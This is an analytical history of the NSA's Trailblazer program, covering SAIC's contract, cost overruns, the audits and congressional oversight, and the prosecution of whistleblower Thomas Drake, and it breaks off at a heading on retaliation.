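William Black Jr. spent almost four decades at the NSA before he retired in 1997 and became an assistant vice president at SAIC. Hayden brought him back in 2000 as deputy director. By 2002 Black was overseeing Trailblazer, and SAIC was its prime contractor. *Contractor has close ties with staff of NSA* (Gorman, 2006) described this history and reported that SAIC's nickname in the intelligence world was "NSA West." Hal Smith and Sam Visner, two other senior managers who had worked on Trailblazer at the NSA, left for jobs at SAIC. Bobby Ray Inman, a former NSA director, had served on the company's board.

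In 2003 an NSA spokeswoman told the Baltimore Sun that Black had sold his SAIC stock when he returned and had for a year stayed out of any matter affecting the company's financial interests. She said three companies had competed for the contract and that the agency had chosen SAIC through a formal process that considered technical questions, management, cost and past performance.

Neither of Gorman's articles contains evidence that Black steered the contract to SAIC, his old employer. She did not report that he scored the bids, spoke to those who did, or gained anything from the result. SAIC was also a plausible choice on its merits, with tens of thousands of employees and long experience of classified work.

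The safeguards were still weaker than they sound. A one-year recusal that began in 2000 ended in 2001, so it no longer kept Black out of the decision when the NSA chose SAIC in September 2002. It is also unclear when he took charge of the program. Gorman wrote in one article that Hayden called him back in 2000 to run Trailblazer, but in the other she placed him over it by 2002. If the earlier date is right, he may have helped shape the requirements on which SAIC later bid. Settling the matter would require records of the competition, including those showing who evaluated the three bids and whether Black saw the result before it was final.

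Mark Hughes, then an executive vice president of SAIC, defended the company's hiring of former officials. He told the Sun in 2003 that SAIC served its customers better when it employed people who understood them, and that one or two ethics violations could destroy its business. Jacques Gansler, a former undersecretary of defense who had come to the Pentagon from a defense contractor, said companies would struggle to navigate government purchasing without such people.

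Close ties between an agency and a contractor can do harm even without corruption. Gorman's sources said that SAIC did not assign enough people with the necessary technical and management skills to Trailblazer, a complaint that came from people in both industry and the NSA. They also said that SAIC did not say no when the NSA made unrealistic demands. A contractor has little reason to talk a customer out of more work. Former colleagues may also find it especially awkward to tell each other that a plan will fail, though this is conjecture. SAIC referred all questions to the NSA, which declined to answer them, so the company's side is mostly missing.

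There is better evidence that Black was overextended than that he showed favoritism. Officials told Gorman that he insisted on making all the key decisions about Trailblazer but had too many other duties to follow it closely. As deputy director, he was helping to run the whole agency. He had the power to settle disputes between divisions, but a program of this size also needed a full-time manager.

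### The slipping schedule

SAIC's 26-month contract was due to end in November 2004. The NSA had scheduled Milestone B, the Pentagon's decision on full development, for December, but postponed it because of technical problems with the demonstration platform. When the auditors issued their report on December 15, the earliest possible date for the milestone was February 2005.

The NSA did not meet the February date either. A panel that advised the director on the agency's transformation recommended that the NSA "rebaseline" Trailblazer, which meant replacing the approved plan of cost, schedule and content against which managers measured its progress. On February 11 the NSA's chief of staff told the auditors that Milestone B would now come late in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2005, which ended on September 30. The demonstration phase, planned for a little over two years, had therefore delayed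 the decision by about nine months.

Rebaselining is sometimes the honest choice, because managers can't use a plan that nobody believes. But it also makes a program look healthier than it is. Had Trailblazer reached Milestone B in September 2005, it would have been nine months late under the old plan but on time under the new one, so an overseer who saw only the new plan would have missed the delay.

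Two months after the reset, Hayden told the senators that the delays had been more dramatic than the extra cost, and that the work had proved far harder than anyone expected.

### What Trailblazer cost

Published figures for Trailblazer run from $280 million to billions of dollars, partly because they count different things.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $280 million | SAIC, in Washington Technology | Estimated price of the 26-month demonstration contract |
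| About $500 million | Gorman | Publicly announced contracts as of April 2005 |
| "A couple to several hundred million" | Hayden, to the Senate in April 2005 | Spending above the NSA's estimate |
| $1.2 billion | Current and former officials, to Gorman in January 2006 | Estimated development cost since the launch |
| "Billions" | Supporters of the ThinThread group | Apparently the whole program |

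Hayden's figure is the easiest to misread because it is an overrun, not a total. He gave it from memory and promised the committee exact numbers later. UPI's *NSA Intel System Over Budget* (2005) noted that, judging by public records, Trailblazer might already be costing twice what the government had first expected.

His testimony and the Sun's estimate are compatible. If the overrun came on top of the $500 million in announced contracts, the total in April 2005 was between $700 million and a little over $1 billion, and nine more months of work could have brought it to $1.2 billion. This check is rough because the announced contracts may already have included part of the overrun, and the NSA may also have had unannounced contracts.

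The $1.2 billion figure is the best public estimate, but it rests on Gorman's anonymous sources. Other outlets have repeated it, including the Center for Public Integrity, which credited the Sun, so the repetition adds no independent support. "Billions" is harder to accept because it implies at least $2 billion for a program that the NSA abandoned within the year. Adding NSA staff salaries or the cost of related modernization projects could perhaps bring the total that high, but it would then no longer measure the same thing as the other figures.

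The auditors' report included a development estimate for the program, the cost of the demonstration effort and the amount that the complaint called wasted, but the government blacked out all three figures before releasing the report.

Trailblazer cost $1.2 billion over six years, an average of $200 million a year. When Hayden took over, he tried to move about that much each year from old systems to new ones, mostly without success. Money was much easier to find after the September 11 attacks. A former official told Gorman that Congress began "throwing money at Trailblazer," which discouraged a more disciplined approach.

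### What the NSA got, and the end of the program

In its comments on the audit, the NSA said that Trailblazer had "already delivered significant capabilities" even though it was still in development. The text that followed is redacted, so the public cannot tell which capabilities the agency meant. The auditors called these comments inaccurate, but the legible part of their explanation is about a different issue. They said they had only reported an accusation from the complaint that the NSA wasted money, and had not made that accusation themselves. In the legible text, they neither accept nor reject the claim about capabilities.

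Gorman's sources described a few isolated analytical and technical tools, along with detailed schematic drawings that covered almost a whole wall. The NSA may have had the same tools in mind, and it could fairly call them capabilities. Some could have been useful to the analysts who had them. But Trailblazer was meant to join such tools into one system, so that an analyst in one division could find what another had collected. By that standard, the program failed even if every tool worked.

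Shortly after the auditors finished, the NSA hired IBM to lead the project. Lieutenant General Keith Alexander succeeded Hayden as director in August 2005 and told the Sun that month that he preferred "smaller steps, more rapidly done" to one big jump. By January 2006 he had decided to revamp Trailblazer instead of scrapping it, according to three intelligence experts. They and others who knew the program doubted that anyone could fix it without starting again.

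There was a case for continuing Trailblazer. Dutch Ruppersberger, a Maryland Democrat on the House intelligence committee whose district included Fort Meade, conceded that the NSA had made mistakes but said that national security depended on the idea behind the program. Inman argued that several projects he considered successes were scaled-down versions of a grander plan but had still moved the agency forward. Both men defended the goal, or part of it, more than the program the NSA had run. The agency still needed a way to search its data, and it could pursue one without keeping Trailblazer's design, contracts or list of 1,000 priorities.

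The NSA abandoned the revamped Trailblazer later in 2006, about three years before its first operating version was due, and turned to a group of smaller programs called Turbulence. John Inglis replaced Black as deputy director that August.

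## What reviewers, auditors and Congress found

In July 2001, five years before the NSA abandoned Trailblazer, outside reviewers concluded that the program was "poorly executed." Inspectors general and members of Congress raised more objections over the next three years. Most of this criticism was classified, and little of it reached the public before 2006.

### Two studies in 2001

The House intelligence committee ordered the July study. The reviewers came from the National Center for Applied Technology, part of a government program that helped defense and intelligence agencies use commercial technology. They examined the work under way in Trailblazer's management office and interviewed key people there. The public knows their conclusions only from a few lines in the 2004 audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General. The reviewers called the program poorly executed and criticized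 an "overly expensive" part of it, but the censor removed the words identifying that part.

The study came fourteen months before the NSA hired SAIC to build the trial version. The reviewers were therefore judging the planning and management of a program that had built very little, and the NSA could still have changed course cheaply.

In response, the agency had changed some of its management and its plan for buying Trailblazer by December 2001, and the official in charge of signals intelligence programs had invited the same team back for a "quick look." The auditors later wrote that these changes promised to address the problems in the first study. They introduced the team's new findings with "despite," so the team evidently still saw something wrong, but the censor removed the details. The invitation counts a little in the NSA's favor, since an official who wanted to bury the first study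 probably wouldn't have asked the same team for another.

The NSA also carried out its own technical reviews during fiscal 2001, with at least one follow-up. A group called the Tiger Team made technical recommendations, but only the line introducing them is public.

### A complaint from Congress

Congress criticized the NSA at about the same time. In a passage that the auditors quoted and attributed to the defense authorization act for fiscal 2002, lawmakers credited the agency with "great strides" in many areas but saw only "modest progress in the area most important to its future," the technical ability to work against the global network. Trailblazer was meant to provide that ability.

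The passage is marked secret, so Congress cannot have printed it in the public law. It probably comes from a classified annex, which lawmakers often attach to defense bills. The printed conference report, the House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2002* (2001), is dated December 12, the same month as the follow-up study.

In the part that survives, lawmakers complained about Trailblazer's slow progress but did not say it was the wrong program. Congress had strongly encouraged the NSA to modernize, as the Congressional Research Service noted that January. NSA managers could respond to this complaint by repairing the program or by pushing it harder. Hayden pushed it harder, although the September 11 attacks were probably a much stronger reason than anything in a defense bill.

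### The support contract

The NSA's own inspector general examined a smaller part of the program, a contract for systems engineering and technical assistance. Under this kind of contract, a company supplies specialists who help a government office write specifications, plan schedules and check what other contractors deliver. The Defense Department's auditors summarized the inspector general's report in one sentence, which described cost increases without a proper basis, excessive labor rates, and management that did not conform to the statement of work, which defines what the contractor must do.

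The public learned of the report in January 2006, after a Freedom of Information Act request. The Baltimore Sun's *Report criticizes project's oversight* quoted a declassified version, in which the inspector general found "inadequate management and oversight" of private contractors during Trailblazer's first three years, and overpayment for their work. In a companion article, Gorman wrote that investigations by Congress and the inspector general had also criticized "confusion" about what Trailblazer would accomplish. The outside experts had warned Hayden about these weaknesses in 1999.

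Sources disagree about the report's date. The Sun placed it in 2003, as does the catalog entry for the Sun's story by IRE (2006), an association of investigative journalists. The Defense Department's auditors list it as report ST-03-0014, dated September 30, 2004. The "03" may mean that the inspector general opened the case in 2003 and finished it a year later. But the auditors may have got the date wrong, since they misdated their own executive summary by a year, and the Sun's reporter had seen a copy of the report. Either way, the NSA had the report before the auditors published theirs.

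The auditors' summary names no company, so it does not show that SAIC had been overcharging the government. *NSA Managers Modified or Supressed Studies on ThinThread and Trailblazer*, a 2011 post on the political blog emptywheel, treated the report as evidence that it had. The report's title refers to a support contract, and most of the three years it covered had passed before SAIC won the demonstration contract in September 2002. SAIC could have held both, but agencies usually try to avoid giving both kinds of contract to one company so that it does not help check its own work.

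The NSA did not comment on the Sun's story, and the auditors' summary does not mention any repayment.

### Congress moves the milestone decision

Congress took its strongest action in November 2003, when section 924 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2004 put the NSA's modernization program under the Pentagon's acquisition chief, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, technology and logistics. The law named Trailblazer first among the projects covered, then Groundbreaker and other large projects. Groundbreaker had handed the NSA's ordinary computer and telephone services to contractors.

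Only the under secretary could now act as milestone decision authority for the major systems, so the NSA's director could not approve the next stage of his own program. The under secretary could not return this power before September 30, 2005. Even then, he first had to determine that the director had put sound purchasing practices in place, consult two senior intelligence officials, obtain the defense secretary's approval, and send a detailed justification to the armed services and intelligence committees of both houses.

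The law put the under secretary in charge of the whole purchase, but it did not cancel Trailblazer, cap its cost or require a comparison with ThinThread. The under secretary could refuse a milestone only when the program reached one, and Milestone B was still more than a year away.

The same act strengthened oversight by people with security clearances, but section 922 made it harder for the public to learn about the NSA. It allowed the director to exempt operational files documenting the technical means of collecting foreign intelligence from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The NSA still had to search these files when a request concerned the specific subject of an official investigation into wrongdoing.

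### How the auditors worked

By the time Congress acted, the Department of Defense Inspector General had been examining Trailblazer and ThinThread for seven months. A letter to the department's fraud hotline had accused the NSA of fraud, waste and abuse in both programs. The audit ran from April 2003 to May 2004. The auditors read mission and operational requirements, contracts and budget papers from November 2000 through October 2003, and interviewed NSA and contractor employees. Technical specialists in the Inspector General's office helped them.

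The auditors limited their review to the complaint. They did not examine the NSA's management control program, a term that normally refers to the internal checks meant to catch waste and error. The audit therefore does little to explain why those checks had not dealt with the problem earlier.

Many of the people interviewed asked the auditors not to identify them, because they feared reprisals from management. The auditors agreed, and they often combined information from several people in one paragraph to support a conclusion. As a result, NSA managers could not easily answer a charge, because they did not know who had made it or what that person had seen, and outsiders cannot tell how many independent witnesses supported any one statement.

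The outside reviewers had also encountered this fear among employees in 1999. Hayden had since made cultural change one of Trailblazer's official goals, but employees were still afraid to criticize the program to an auditor whose job was to hear them.

### What the complaint alleged and what the auditors concluded

The complaint alleged that the NSA had wasted a large sum on Trailblazer, "disregarded solutions to urgent U.S. national security needs," and modified or suppressed studies. The censor removed most of a fourth allegation, which concerned ThinThread.

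The line about disregarded solutions is the accusation that the auditors set out to examine, though writers often quote it as the audit's main finding. NSA managers objected that it was inaccurate. The auditors replied that the managers' comments were inaccurate and that the report addressed the major issues they had raised. This exchange shows that the auditors did not think the NSA had refuted the allegation, but in the legible text they do not adopt it as their own conclusion. They also said explicitly that they had only reported the allegation about waste.

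When NSA managers asked for the source of the claim that studies had been modified or suppressed, the auditors replied that they had "documented information to support this statement" but had promised to protect their sources. Emptywheel read this as confirmation that managers had tried to hide tests in which ThinThread did better than Trailblazer. The auditors stood by the claim, which gives it some weight, but part of the statement is censored, and the legible text does not identify the studies or any changes made to them. The studies may have included ThinThread's test results, but the public record does not establish this.

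The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained the first public copy of the audit report in 2011. Its *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste* quotes the auditors' two findings. The auditors found that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" to develop a digital network exploitation system that could not fully exploit the intelligence available to analysts. They also found that the agency's transformation effort "may be developing a less capable long-term" system that would take longer and cost significantly more.

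POGO linked only the second finding to Trailblazer. The first may be mainly about something else. The auditors wrote in their executive summary that the NSA had enhanced its existing digital network exploitation systems. In a 2006 passage quoted by emptywheel, the Sun reported that the auditors had found ThinThread's ability to sort data in 2001 far superior to that of another NSA system in place in 2004. That system was probably not Trailblazer, which was still in its trial phase. If these passages refer to the same equipment, the auditors were criticizing the NSA for spending money on a stopgap that did too little, and separately warning that its long-term replacement might also disappoint.

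Eddington's less censored copy shows that the auditors were comparing Trailblazer with ThinThread in their second finding. According to the Sun, they also wanted the NSA to deploy and improve ThinThread, which went well beyond what the agency's own testers had concluded in March 2002.

The auditors were right to hedge the finding with "may," because in 2004 nobody could measure what a finished Trailblazer would do. Their concern about time and cost proved justified within months, when the schedule slipped again. Their judgment about capability is harder to check because the NSA never finished Trailblazer and so never tested it directly against ThinThread. Trailblazer's failure does not prove that ThinThread would have worked across the whole agency.

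One appendix may contain the comparison outsiders would most like to see. Its visible headings cover the capabilities of different systems, an "optimal system" and a cost analysis. One unredacted sentence introduces a hypothetical scenario that may be better in both complexity and cost. The censor removed the names of the systems, the assumptions and the figures.

### Six recommendations and the NSA's answer

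The auditors sent the NSA a draft in 2004, and the agency answered in August. The table shows the surviving parts of the six recommendations, all addressed to the director, and how the auditors classified his answers.

| Recommendation | What the public copy shows | The NSA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 | Text censored | Rejected |
| A.2 | Text censored; the auditors rewrote it to make its meaning clearer | Rejected |
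| A.3 | Text censored | Partly accepted |
| B.1 | Appoint an independent team to carry out an assessment | Partly accepted |
| B.2 | Give the results to the official deciding on Milestone B | Partly accepted |
| B.3 | Mostly censored; it concerned the same assessment | Partly accepted |

The NSA had written that it agreed with B.2 and B.3, but the auditors counted these answers as partial because both depended on the assessment in B.1, which the agency had not firmly promised to carry out. Trailblazer's managers and the executive office above them planned to decide for themselves whether to agree to this review of their own program, after getting estimates from the review team and working out the effect on cost and schedule.

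Hayden's broadest defense was that "the world's most advanced cryptologic experts" had assessed the situation and were confident in what the NSA was doing. The argument had some force, because the agency employed people who understood intercepted traffic far better than an auditor could. But the legible text does not name the experts or give their reasoning, and if they were NSA staff, they worked for the director whose choice was in dispute. ThinThread's builders were also NSA experts and had reached the opposite conclusion, so expertise could settle the matter only if both groups' claims were tested the same way.

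In their detailed comments, NSA managers said the auditors had left out significant information and included some that was wrong or misleading. They said the auditors had documented no evidence to support the complaint, and asked the auditors to emphasize the agency's cooperation with Congress. The auditors corrected some wording after going back to their sources but kept their main conclusions.

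The managers' stronger argument was that outsiders were already due to examine the demonstration platform. An NSA office separate from the program was checking it against 29 criteria. The Joint Interoperability Test Command, a Defense Department testing organization, had staff in Trailblazer's offices by November 2003 and would assess how the system performed in operation. The results would go to the milestone decision authority before Milestone B.

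These checks could have exposed a platform that did not work. But as the managers described them, they would measure Trailblazer against its own criteria. A program can meet its own criteria and still be a poor purchase if another system does the same work for a tenth of the price. The auditors' second finding was about that comparison.

The agency accepted the idea of an independent assessment and said it expected the result to validate everything in its response. It also offered to send the results to both inspectors general and the NSA's lawyers. The auditors commended the first steps toward appointing a team.

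### The reply of February 2005

The final audit came out on December 15, 2004, in fifty numbered copies. The distribution list included the NSA, four senior Pentagon offices and the inspectors general of three other intelligence agencies. It also included the chairman and ranking minority member of six congressional committees and subcommittees responsible for intelligence, armed services and defense spending in both houses. At least twelve congressional offices were supposed to receive the findings more than a year before the NSA gave up on Trailblazer.

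Department rules required the NSA and the auditors to resolve all the recommendations promptly. The auditors asked for further comments by January 15, including the NSA's plans for completing the independent assessment before Milestone B. In August the agency had said it intended to have the results in time for the milestone, then scheduled for December, but the assessment had not begun when the final audit appeared.

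Maria O'Connor, the NSA's chief of staff, replied on February 11, almost four weeks after the deadline. She wrote that the latest postponement of Milestone B left enough time for the assessment. According to an internal staff paper prepared three days earlier, the team was still being formed, its first meeting was planned for March, and its report was expected by May 31. The staff advised against a formal plan to reduce the risks because they thought the assessment posed very little risk to the cost or schedule of the agency's programs.

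The NSA's reply was a reasonable answer to the narrow question about timing, but there was time for the review only because Trailblazer had fallen so far behind. Nothing in the unredacted part of the reply indicates that the agency had reconsidered the two recommendations it had rejected. The released papers end there, so they do not show whether the team met its May deadline or what it concluded.

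### What the censor removed

POGO received its copy in June 2011, six and a half years after the auditors finished. John Greenewald, who runs the document archive The Black Vault, requested the inspector general's records on Trailblazer in September 2013 and received the audit in March 2016, still heavily censored. The Department of Defense Inspector General told him that the missing passages fell under three Freedom of Information Act exemptions, which cover classified national security information, information that a separate law protects, and internal government advice.

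Some of what the public cannot read was never classified. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold information about its organization and activities whether or not it is classified. The audit marks at least one recommendation from the July 2001 study as unclassified, but the government withheld it under that law and the exemption for internal advice. Officials may well give franker advice if they expect it to stay private, but that reason had become weak by 2016, when the program had been over for ten years and the advice was fifteen years old.

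Other redactions may protect real intelligence methods, since the auditors had to describe how the systems worked to compare them. Outside readers cannot always tell which ones do. The Department of Defense Inspector General still lists the report as classified on its website, beside a link to the public version. Eddington's lawsuit later restored some passages, including one of the most embarrassing for the NSA, the favorable judgment of ThinThread.

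### Findings without force

None of the reviewers could make the NSA act. There are good reasons not to give auditors that power, since they can misjudge technology and do not have to run the system they recommend. But the arrangement works only if someone with more power acts on their findings.

Congress used part of its power over the program. It ordered the first study, complained about slow progress and moved the milestone decision to the Pentagon, but it kept funding Trailblazer. The spending committees could have withheld that money until the NSA compared Trailblazer with ThinThread, but no public document shows that they did.

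At Milestone B, the under secretary could refuse to let Trailblazer into full development, which would have forced the program to stop or change. But the program kept postponing the milestone, and went on spending in the earlier phase for at least nine months.

Reviewers with security clearances had found serious problems about five years before the NSA abandoned the program, but the agency could decide how to respond. It changed some of its management after the first study, rejected two of the auditors' six recommendations and attached conditions to the other four. The NSA had a new director when it dropped Trailblazer in 2006, and none of the released documents attributes the decision to any of these reviews.

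## The complaint, the FBI raids and the prosecution of Thomas Drake

Four people had already failed to persuade the NSA when they filed the complaint that led to the Pentagon's audit. William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Ed Loomis had built ThinThread, and Diane Roark had monitored the agency for the House intelligence committee. Thomas Drake, a senior executive still at the NSA, did not sign the complaint but became a major source for the auditors. In 2007 the FBI raided the homes of people in this group, including Drake's, and in 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten felony counts.

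The group had two grievances that later accounts often merge: that the NSA had wasted money on Trailblazer after turning down a cheaper system, and that after September 11 it had intercepted, without warrants, the international calls and emails of people in the United States. The Pentagon's auditors examined only the complaint about waste. The FBI was looking for the source of a newspaper story about warrantless surveillance, but the case it eventually built against Drake concerned his contacts with a different reporter, who wrote mostly about Trailblazer and ThinThread.

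### Talking to Congress

By early 2000, NSA employees were telling Roark what they thought of the agency's plans. In April, Hayden wrote to the workforce about people who had met with the agency's congressional overseers and argued against a position the NSA had already adopted. He said such actions would seriously harm his effort to transform the agency and that he could not tolerate them.

Hayden had a reasonable concern, because an agency can't carry out a plan if every office that loses an argument reopens it in Congress. But the committee also needed to hear from people who disagreed with him, since a director will naturally present his own decisions in a good light. A 1912 law protects federal employees' right to give information to Congress but offers them no way to enforce that right. The memo gave employees who were already afraid to speak frankly another reason to keep quiet.

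### The complaint of September 2002

Roark retired in May 2002, after the three builders had left the NSA, so none of the four worked for the government when they wrote to the Department of Defense Inspector General that September. The NSA could not fire or demote them, but they also had no inside view of Trailblazer.

Thomas Drake had worked on NSA contracts for more than a decade before the agency hired him in August 2001. His first day was September 11. His job was mainly to make the NSA more efficient, which gave him a reason to care about waste. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaks and the Law* (2011), Drake took his concerns to his immediate boss, who sent him to the NSA's inspector general. He testified under subpoena to a House intelligence subcommittee in 2001 and to Congress's joint inquiry into the attacks in 2002, and later spoke to the Pentagon's auditors. His lawyers,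 Wyda and Boardman, wrote in *Defendant's Sentencing Memorandum* (2011) that he had also emailed the NSA's director.

Roark pursued the surveillance complaint separately. She tried to reach her committee's chairman Porter Goss, Vice President Cheney's lawyer David Addington, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist, but had no success with any of them.

The complaint led to an official investigation of Trailblazer, and the auditors' findings largely supported the complainants. But the report was classified, and the program continued. Sources told Washingtonian (2011) that when the report was kept secret, everyone involved understood that official channels would not bring the attention they had hoped for.

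### Drake and the reporter

Siobhan Gorman covered the intelligence agencies for the Baltimore Sun. The most detailed account of how Drake came to talk to her is in the government's indictment, *United States of America v. Thomas Andrews Drake* (Grand Jury for the District of Maryland, 2010). Prosecutors never had to prove its accusations at trial. The indictment calls Gorman "Reporter A" and Roark "Person A," but journalists soon identified both.

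According to the grand jury, Roark asked Drake in November 2005 whether he would speak to Gorman. Roark denies this. "I never urged him to do it," she told Smithsonian magazine, adding that she had known he could lose his job. Drake opened an account with Hushmail, an encrypted email service, and wrote to Gorman under an alias. Before giving her anything, he required that she never reveal who he was, never rely on him as her only source for a piece of information, and never tell him who her other sources were.

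The grand jury alleged that Drake and the reporter then exchanged hundreds of emails and met up to six times around Washington. It also alleged that Drake used the NSA's classified network to research future stories, questioned colleagues who did not know why he was asking, and commented on drafts of her articles.

Jane Mayer explained Drake's reasoning in *The Secret Sharer*, a May 2011 New Yorker article. He had looked up the rules and concluded that if he gave a reporter only unclassified information, the worst the NSA was likely to do was fire him. His lawyers confirmed in court that he had given Gorman two documents but said he had believed both were unclassified.

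Drake was not behind all of the Sun's reporting on Trailblazer. The grand jury linked him only to articles published after February 27, 2006, and Gorman's long article on the program's failure had appeared that January.

### The raids of 2007

In December 2005 James Risen and Eric Lichtblau revealed the warrantless surveillance program in the New York Times, and the government began looking for their source. The FBI had some reason to look at the ThinThread group. Its members knew the NSA's systems well, and those who had built ThinThread believed that the agency had used parts of it in the secret program. They had also made their opposition clear to officials.

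In July 2007 FBI agents searched the complainants' homes and took papers and computers. Washingtonian described raids on the homes of all four, although other accounts list only Roark, Binney and Wiebe. Binney said agents pointed guns at him and his wife. Prosecutors never charged any of the complainants.

Agents searched Drake's house in Glenwood, Maryland, on November 28. He talked to them without a lawyer and, by his account, said he had never spoken to the Times but had given the Sun unclassified information about Trailblazer. The NSA suspended his security clearance the same day. He resigned in April 2008, when the agency was about to dismiss him.

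Steven Tyrrell, the first prosecutor on the case, drafted an indictment that accused Drake of conspiracy and of disclosing classified information to a reporter, according to Washingtonian. The draft listed Roark and the three builders as co-conspirators whom the government did not plan to charge. William Welch took over in 2009 and dropped the conspiracy and disclosure charges.

### The ten charges

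On April 14, 2010, the grand jury charged Drake with five counts of willfully keeping national defense information, one of obstructing justice and four of lying to the FBI. He faced up to 35 years in prison. The retention charges fell under the Espionage Act of 1917, but he was not accused of spying for a foreign country. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the grand jury had not charged him with disclosing classified information.

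This choice made the case easier to prove. A disclosure charge would have required evidence about what Gorman received. For retention, prosecutors had to show that Drake knowingly kept documents he had no right to have and that they related to the national defense. Agents had found these five documents in his possession:

| Count | Document | The grand jury's description | The defense's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
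| 1 | "What a Success" | Classified email | The NSA should never have classified it |
| 2 | "Regular Meetings" | Two-page classified document | It carried an "unclassified" stamp |
| 3 | "Volume is our Friend" | Four-page classified document, apparently an email | Drake kept it by accident among papers from the audit |
| 4 | "Trial and Testing" | Three-page classified document, apparently an email | The same |
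| 5 | "Collections Sites" | Five-page classified document, apparently an email | The same |

Drake had signed five security agreements between 1989 and 2001 promising never to reveal protected information without the NSA's consent, and he had been trained not to take classified material home. The grand jury alleged that he pasted classified passages into an untitled Word document so that printed copies would carry no classification markings. It also alleged that he scanned documents and emailed them to Gorman, then shredded papers and deleted files because he knew the FBI was investigating leaks.

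If these allegations were true, keeping the documents in Drake's house would have carried the same risk whatever his motive. Prosecutors could also argue that a secrecy system cannot work if each employee decides which secrets deserve protection. Lanny Breuer, who headed the Justice Department's criminal division, said that Drake had violated the government's trust and that national security required vigorous prosecution of such conduct.

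In February 2011 prosecutors asked the court to keep Drake's motives out of the trial. They wanted to stop the defense from arguing that he was a whistleblower or that intelligence agencies classify too much, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Overclassification is "Irrelevant," Drake Prosecutors Say*. The request had a legal basis, because willful retention can be a crime whatever the reason for it. But granting it would have left jurors with little idea why an efficiency specialist kept many papers about NSA programs at home.

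In a court filing quoted by emptywheel, Drake's lawyers asked for the inspector general's records to show that he had not willfully kept the last three documents and that any false statements came from confusion or poor memory. They said the documents were among thousands of unclassified pages he had collected in connection with the audit. If so, he had carelessly overlooked a few sensitive pages rather than deliberately kept them.

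### Two disputed documents

At a hearing on March 31, 2011, Drake's lawyers showed the judge, Richard Bennett, that "Regular Meetings," one of the two remaining documents, was stamped "unclassified." The NSA had also posted it on its internal network. Welch acknowledged the stamp but said that it was an error and that the contents still related to the national defense.

The law supported Welch more than one might expect. Except for codes and communications intelligence, the espionage laws cover information "relating to the national defense," a broader category than classified information. Four days later Bennett refused to dismiss the charge, according to the Knight Institute's *District Ct. Op., United States v. Drake* (2011). The ruling allowed the charge to go to a jury, but the government would still have had to prove that Drake willfully kept a document he had no right to have, and the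 stamp would have made that difficult.

The government declassified the email "What a Success" in July 2010, three months after using it to charge Drake with a felony. J. William Leonard, who had run the federal office that oversees the classification system, was ready to testify that the email had never contained any classified information. Secrecy News' *Handling of Drake Leak Case Was "Unconscionable," Court Said* (2011) reported that after the case ended, Drake's lawyers asked the court to let Leonard file a formal complaint about it. Bennett agreed the same day. The email became public a year later, and Leonard was still corresponding with his former office about his complaint at the end of 2012.

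Declassifying a document does not prove that classifying it was a mistake, since information can become less sensitive. But three months is a short time for an email already several years old to become less sensitive.

### Why the government dropped the felonies

The trial was due to open on June 13, 2011. In the weeks before, the two sides fought over the Classified Information Procedures Act, which governs how courts handle secrets in criminal trials. Under this law, each side tells the judge which classified facts it expects to reveal, and the judge decides which ones the trial needs. The government can then offer a substitute, such as an unclassified summary or a copy with some words removed. If the judge finds the substitute unfair to the defendant, the government must choose between revealing the secret and giving up the evidence.

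Prosecutors proposed removing every reference to a certain technology from the exhibits. Bennett rejected some of their proposed substitutes, and on June 9 they offered Drake a plea agreement. The Department of Justice's *Former NSA Senior Executive Pleads Guilty to Unauthorized Access of Government Computer* (2011) explained that the rulings would have put highly classified information in public exhibits and that the NSA had concluded this would harm national security.

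The government's explanation is plausible, since the dates fit and the NSA was unlikely to accept a public discussion of how it collected signals, but it is probably incomplete. The Knight Institute's *Gov't Mot. to Dismiss Indictment at time of Sentencing* (2011) describes the rulings as only part of the reason. Critics thought the case was weak, and The Nation's *Government Case Against Whistleblower Thomas Drake Collapses* described the prosecution as an attempt to convict a man for leaking unclassified information. Bennett had also written before the trial that there was no evidence Gorman had used any allegedly classified information found in Drake's house.

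The other five counts also depended partly on this dispute. The grand jury accused Drake of lying when he said that he never gave Gorman classified information, never took classified documents home, copied only unclassified passages and never took notes containing classified information. To prove that any of these statements was a lie, prosecutors had to show that something was classified. The obstruction charge did not require this, because destroying unclassified papers to hinder an investigation is also a crime, but Drake's defenders said that the government's own expert had found no destroyed evidence.

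### The plea

Drake had refused earlier offers, including one that would have required him to help prosecute the others. On June 10 he pleaded guilty to exceeding his authorized use of a government computer, a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. In the facts attached to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Thomas Andrews Drake* (2011), he admitted that between February 2006 and March 2007 he had used the NSA's internal network to obtain official information, which he then passed to someone not authorized to have it.

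Those facts do not describe the information as classified. The Department of Justice was similarly careful in its announcement, saying that Drake had accessed "classified NSA computer systems" to obtain "information." Such systems can also hold unclassified information. His lawyers told the court that the crime involved no mishandling of classified information. Even so, Drake had admitted that he knew the NSA allowed only official use of the network and that he broke this rule each time he collected information for Gorman.

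In the plea agreement, Drake also gave up his right to request records of the investigation and prosecution under the Freedom of Information Act. Such requests were one of the few ways he could have tested his claim that the government had prosecuted him in retaliation.

### Sentencing

Prosecutors had agreed not to oppose a sentence without prison, but at the hearing on July 15 Welch asked for a $50,000 fine to "send a message" to other employees. The Baltimore Sun quoted him as calling the offense "really theft." He noted that Drake had recently received the Ridenhour Prize, a $10,000 award for whistleblowers, and argued that the fine should at least offset the prize money.

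Bennett sentenced Drake to a year of probation and 240 hours of community service, with no fine. The case had already cost Drake more than $82,000 in lawyers' fees, and he took out a second mortgage to pay for them. He had lost his clearance and was five years short of qualifying for a federal pension. Strayer University had dismissed him in the middle of a semester, days after the indictment, and he was working at an Apple store.

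The judge told Drake that he had been careless and had shown poor judgment, but he criticized the government much more harshly for its delay. Nearly two and a half years had passed between the search of Drake's house and the indictment, and another fourteen months before the government dropped the charges. "That's four years of hell that a citizen goes through," the judge said, according to the transcript that Secrecy News obtained. He called the wait for an indictment "unconscionable" and compared it with the British searches that had led Americans to write the Bill of Rights. Welch said that he could not explain the delay.

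In these remarks, Bennett condemned how long the government had left Drake waiting. He did not find that anyone had brought the case to punish Drake for complaining about Trailblazer, though people sometimes cite the remarks as a ruling that the government persecuted a whistleblower.

### Was it retaliation?

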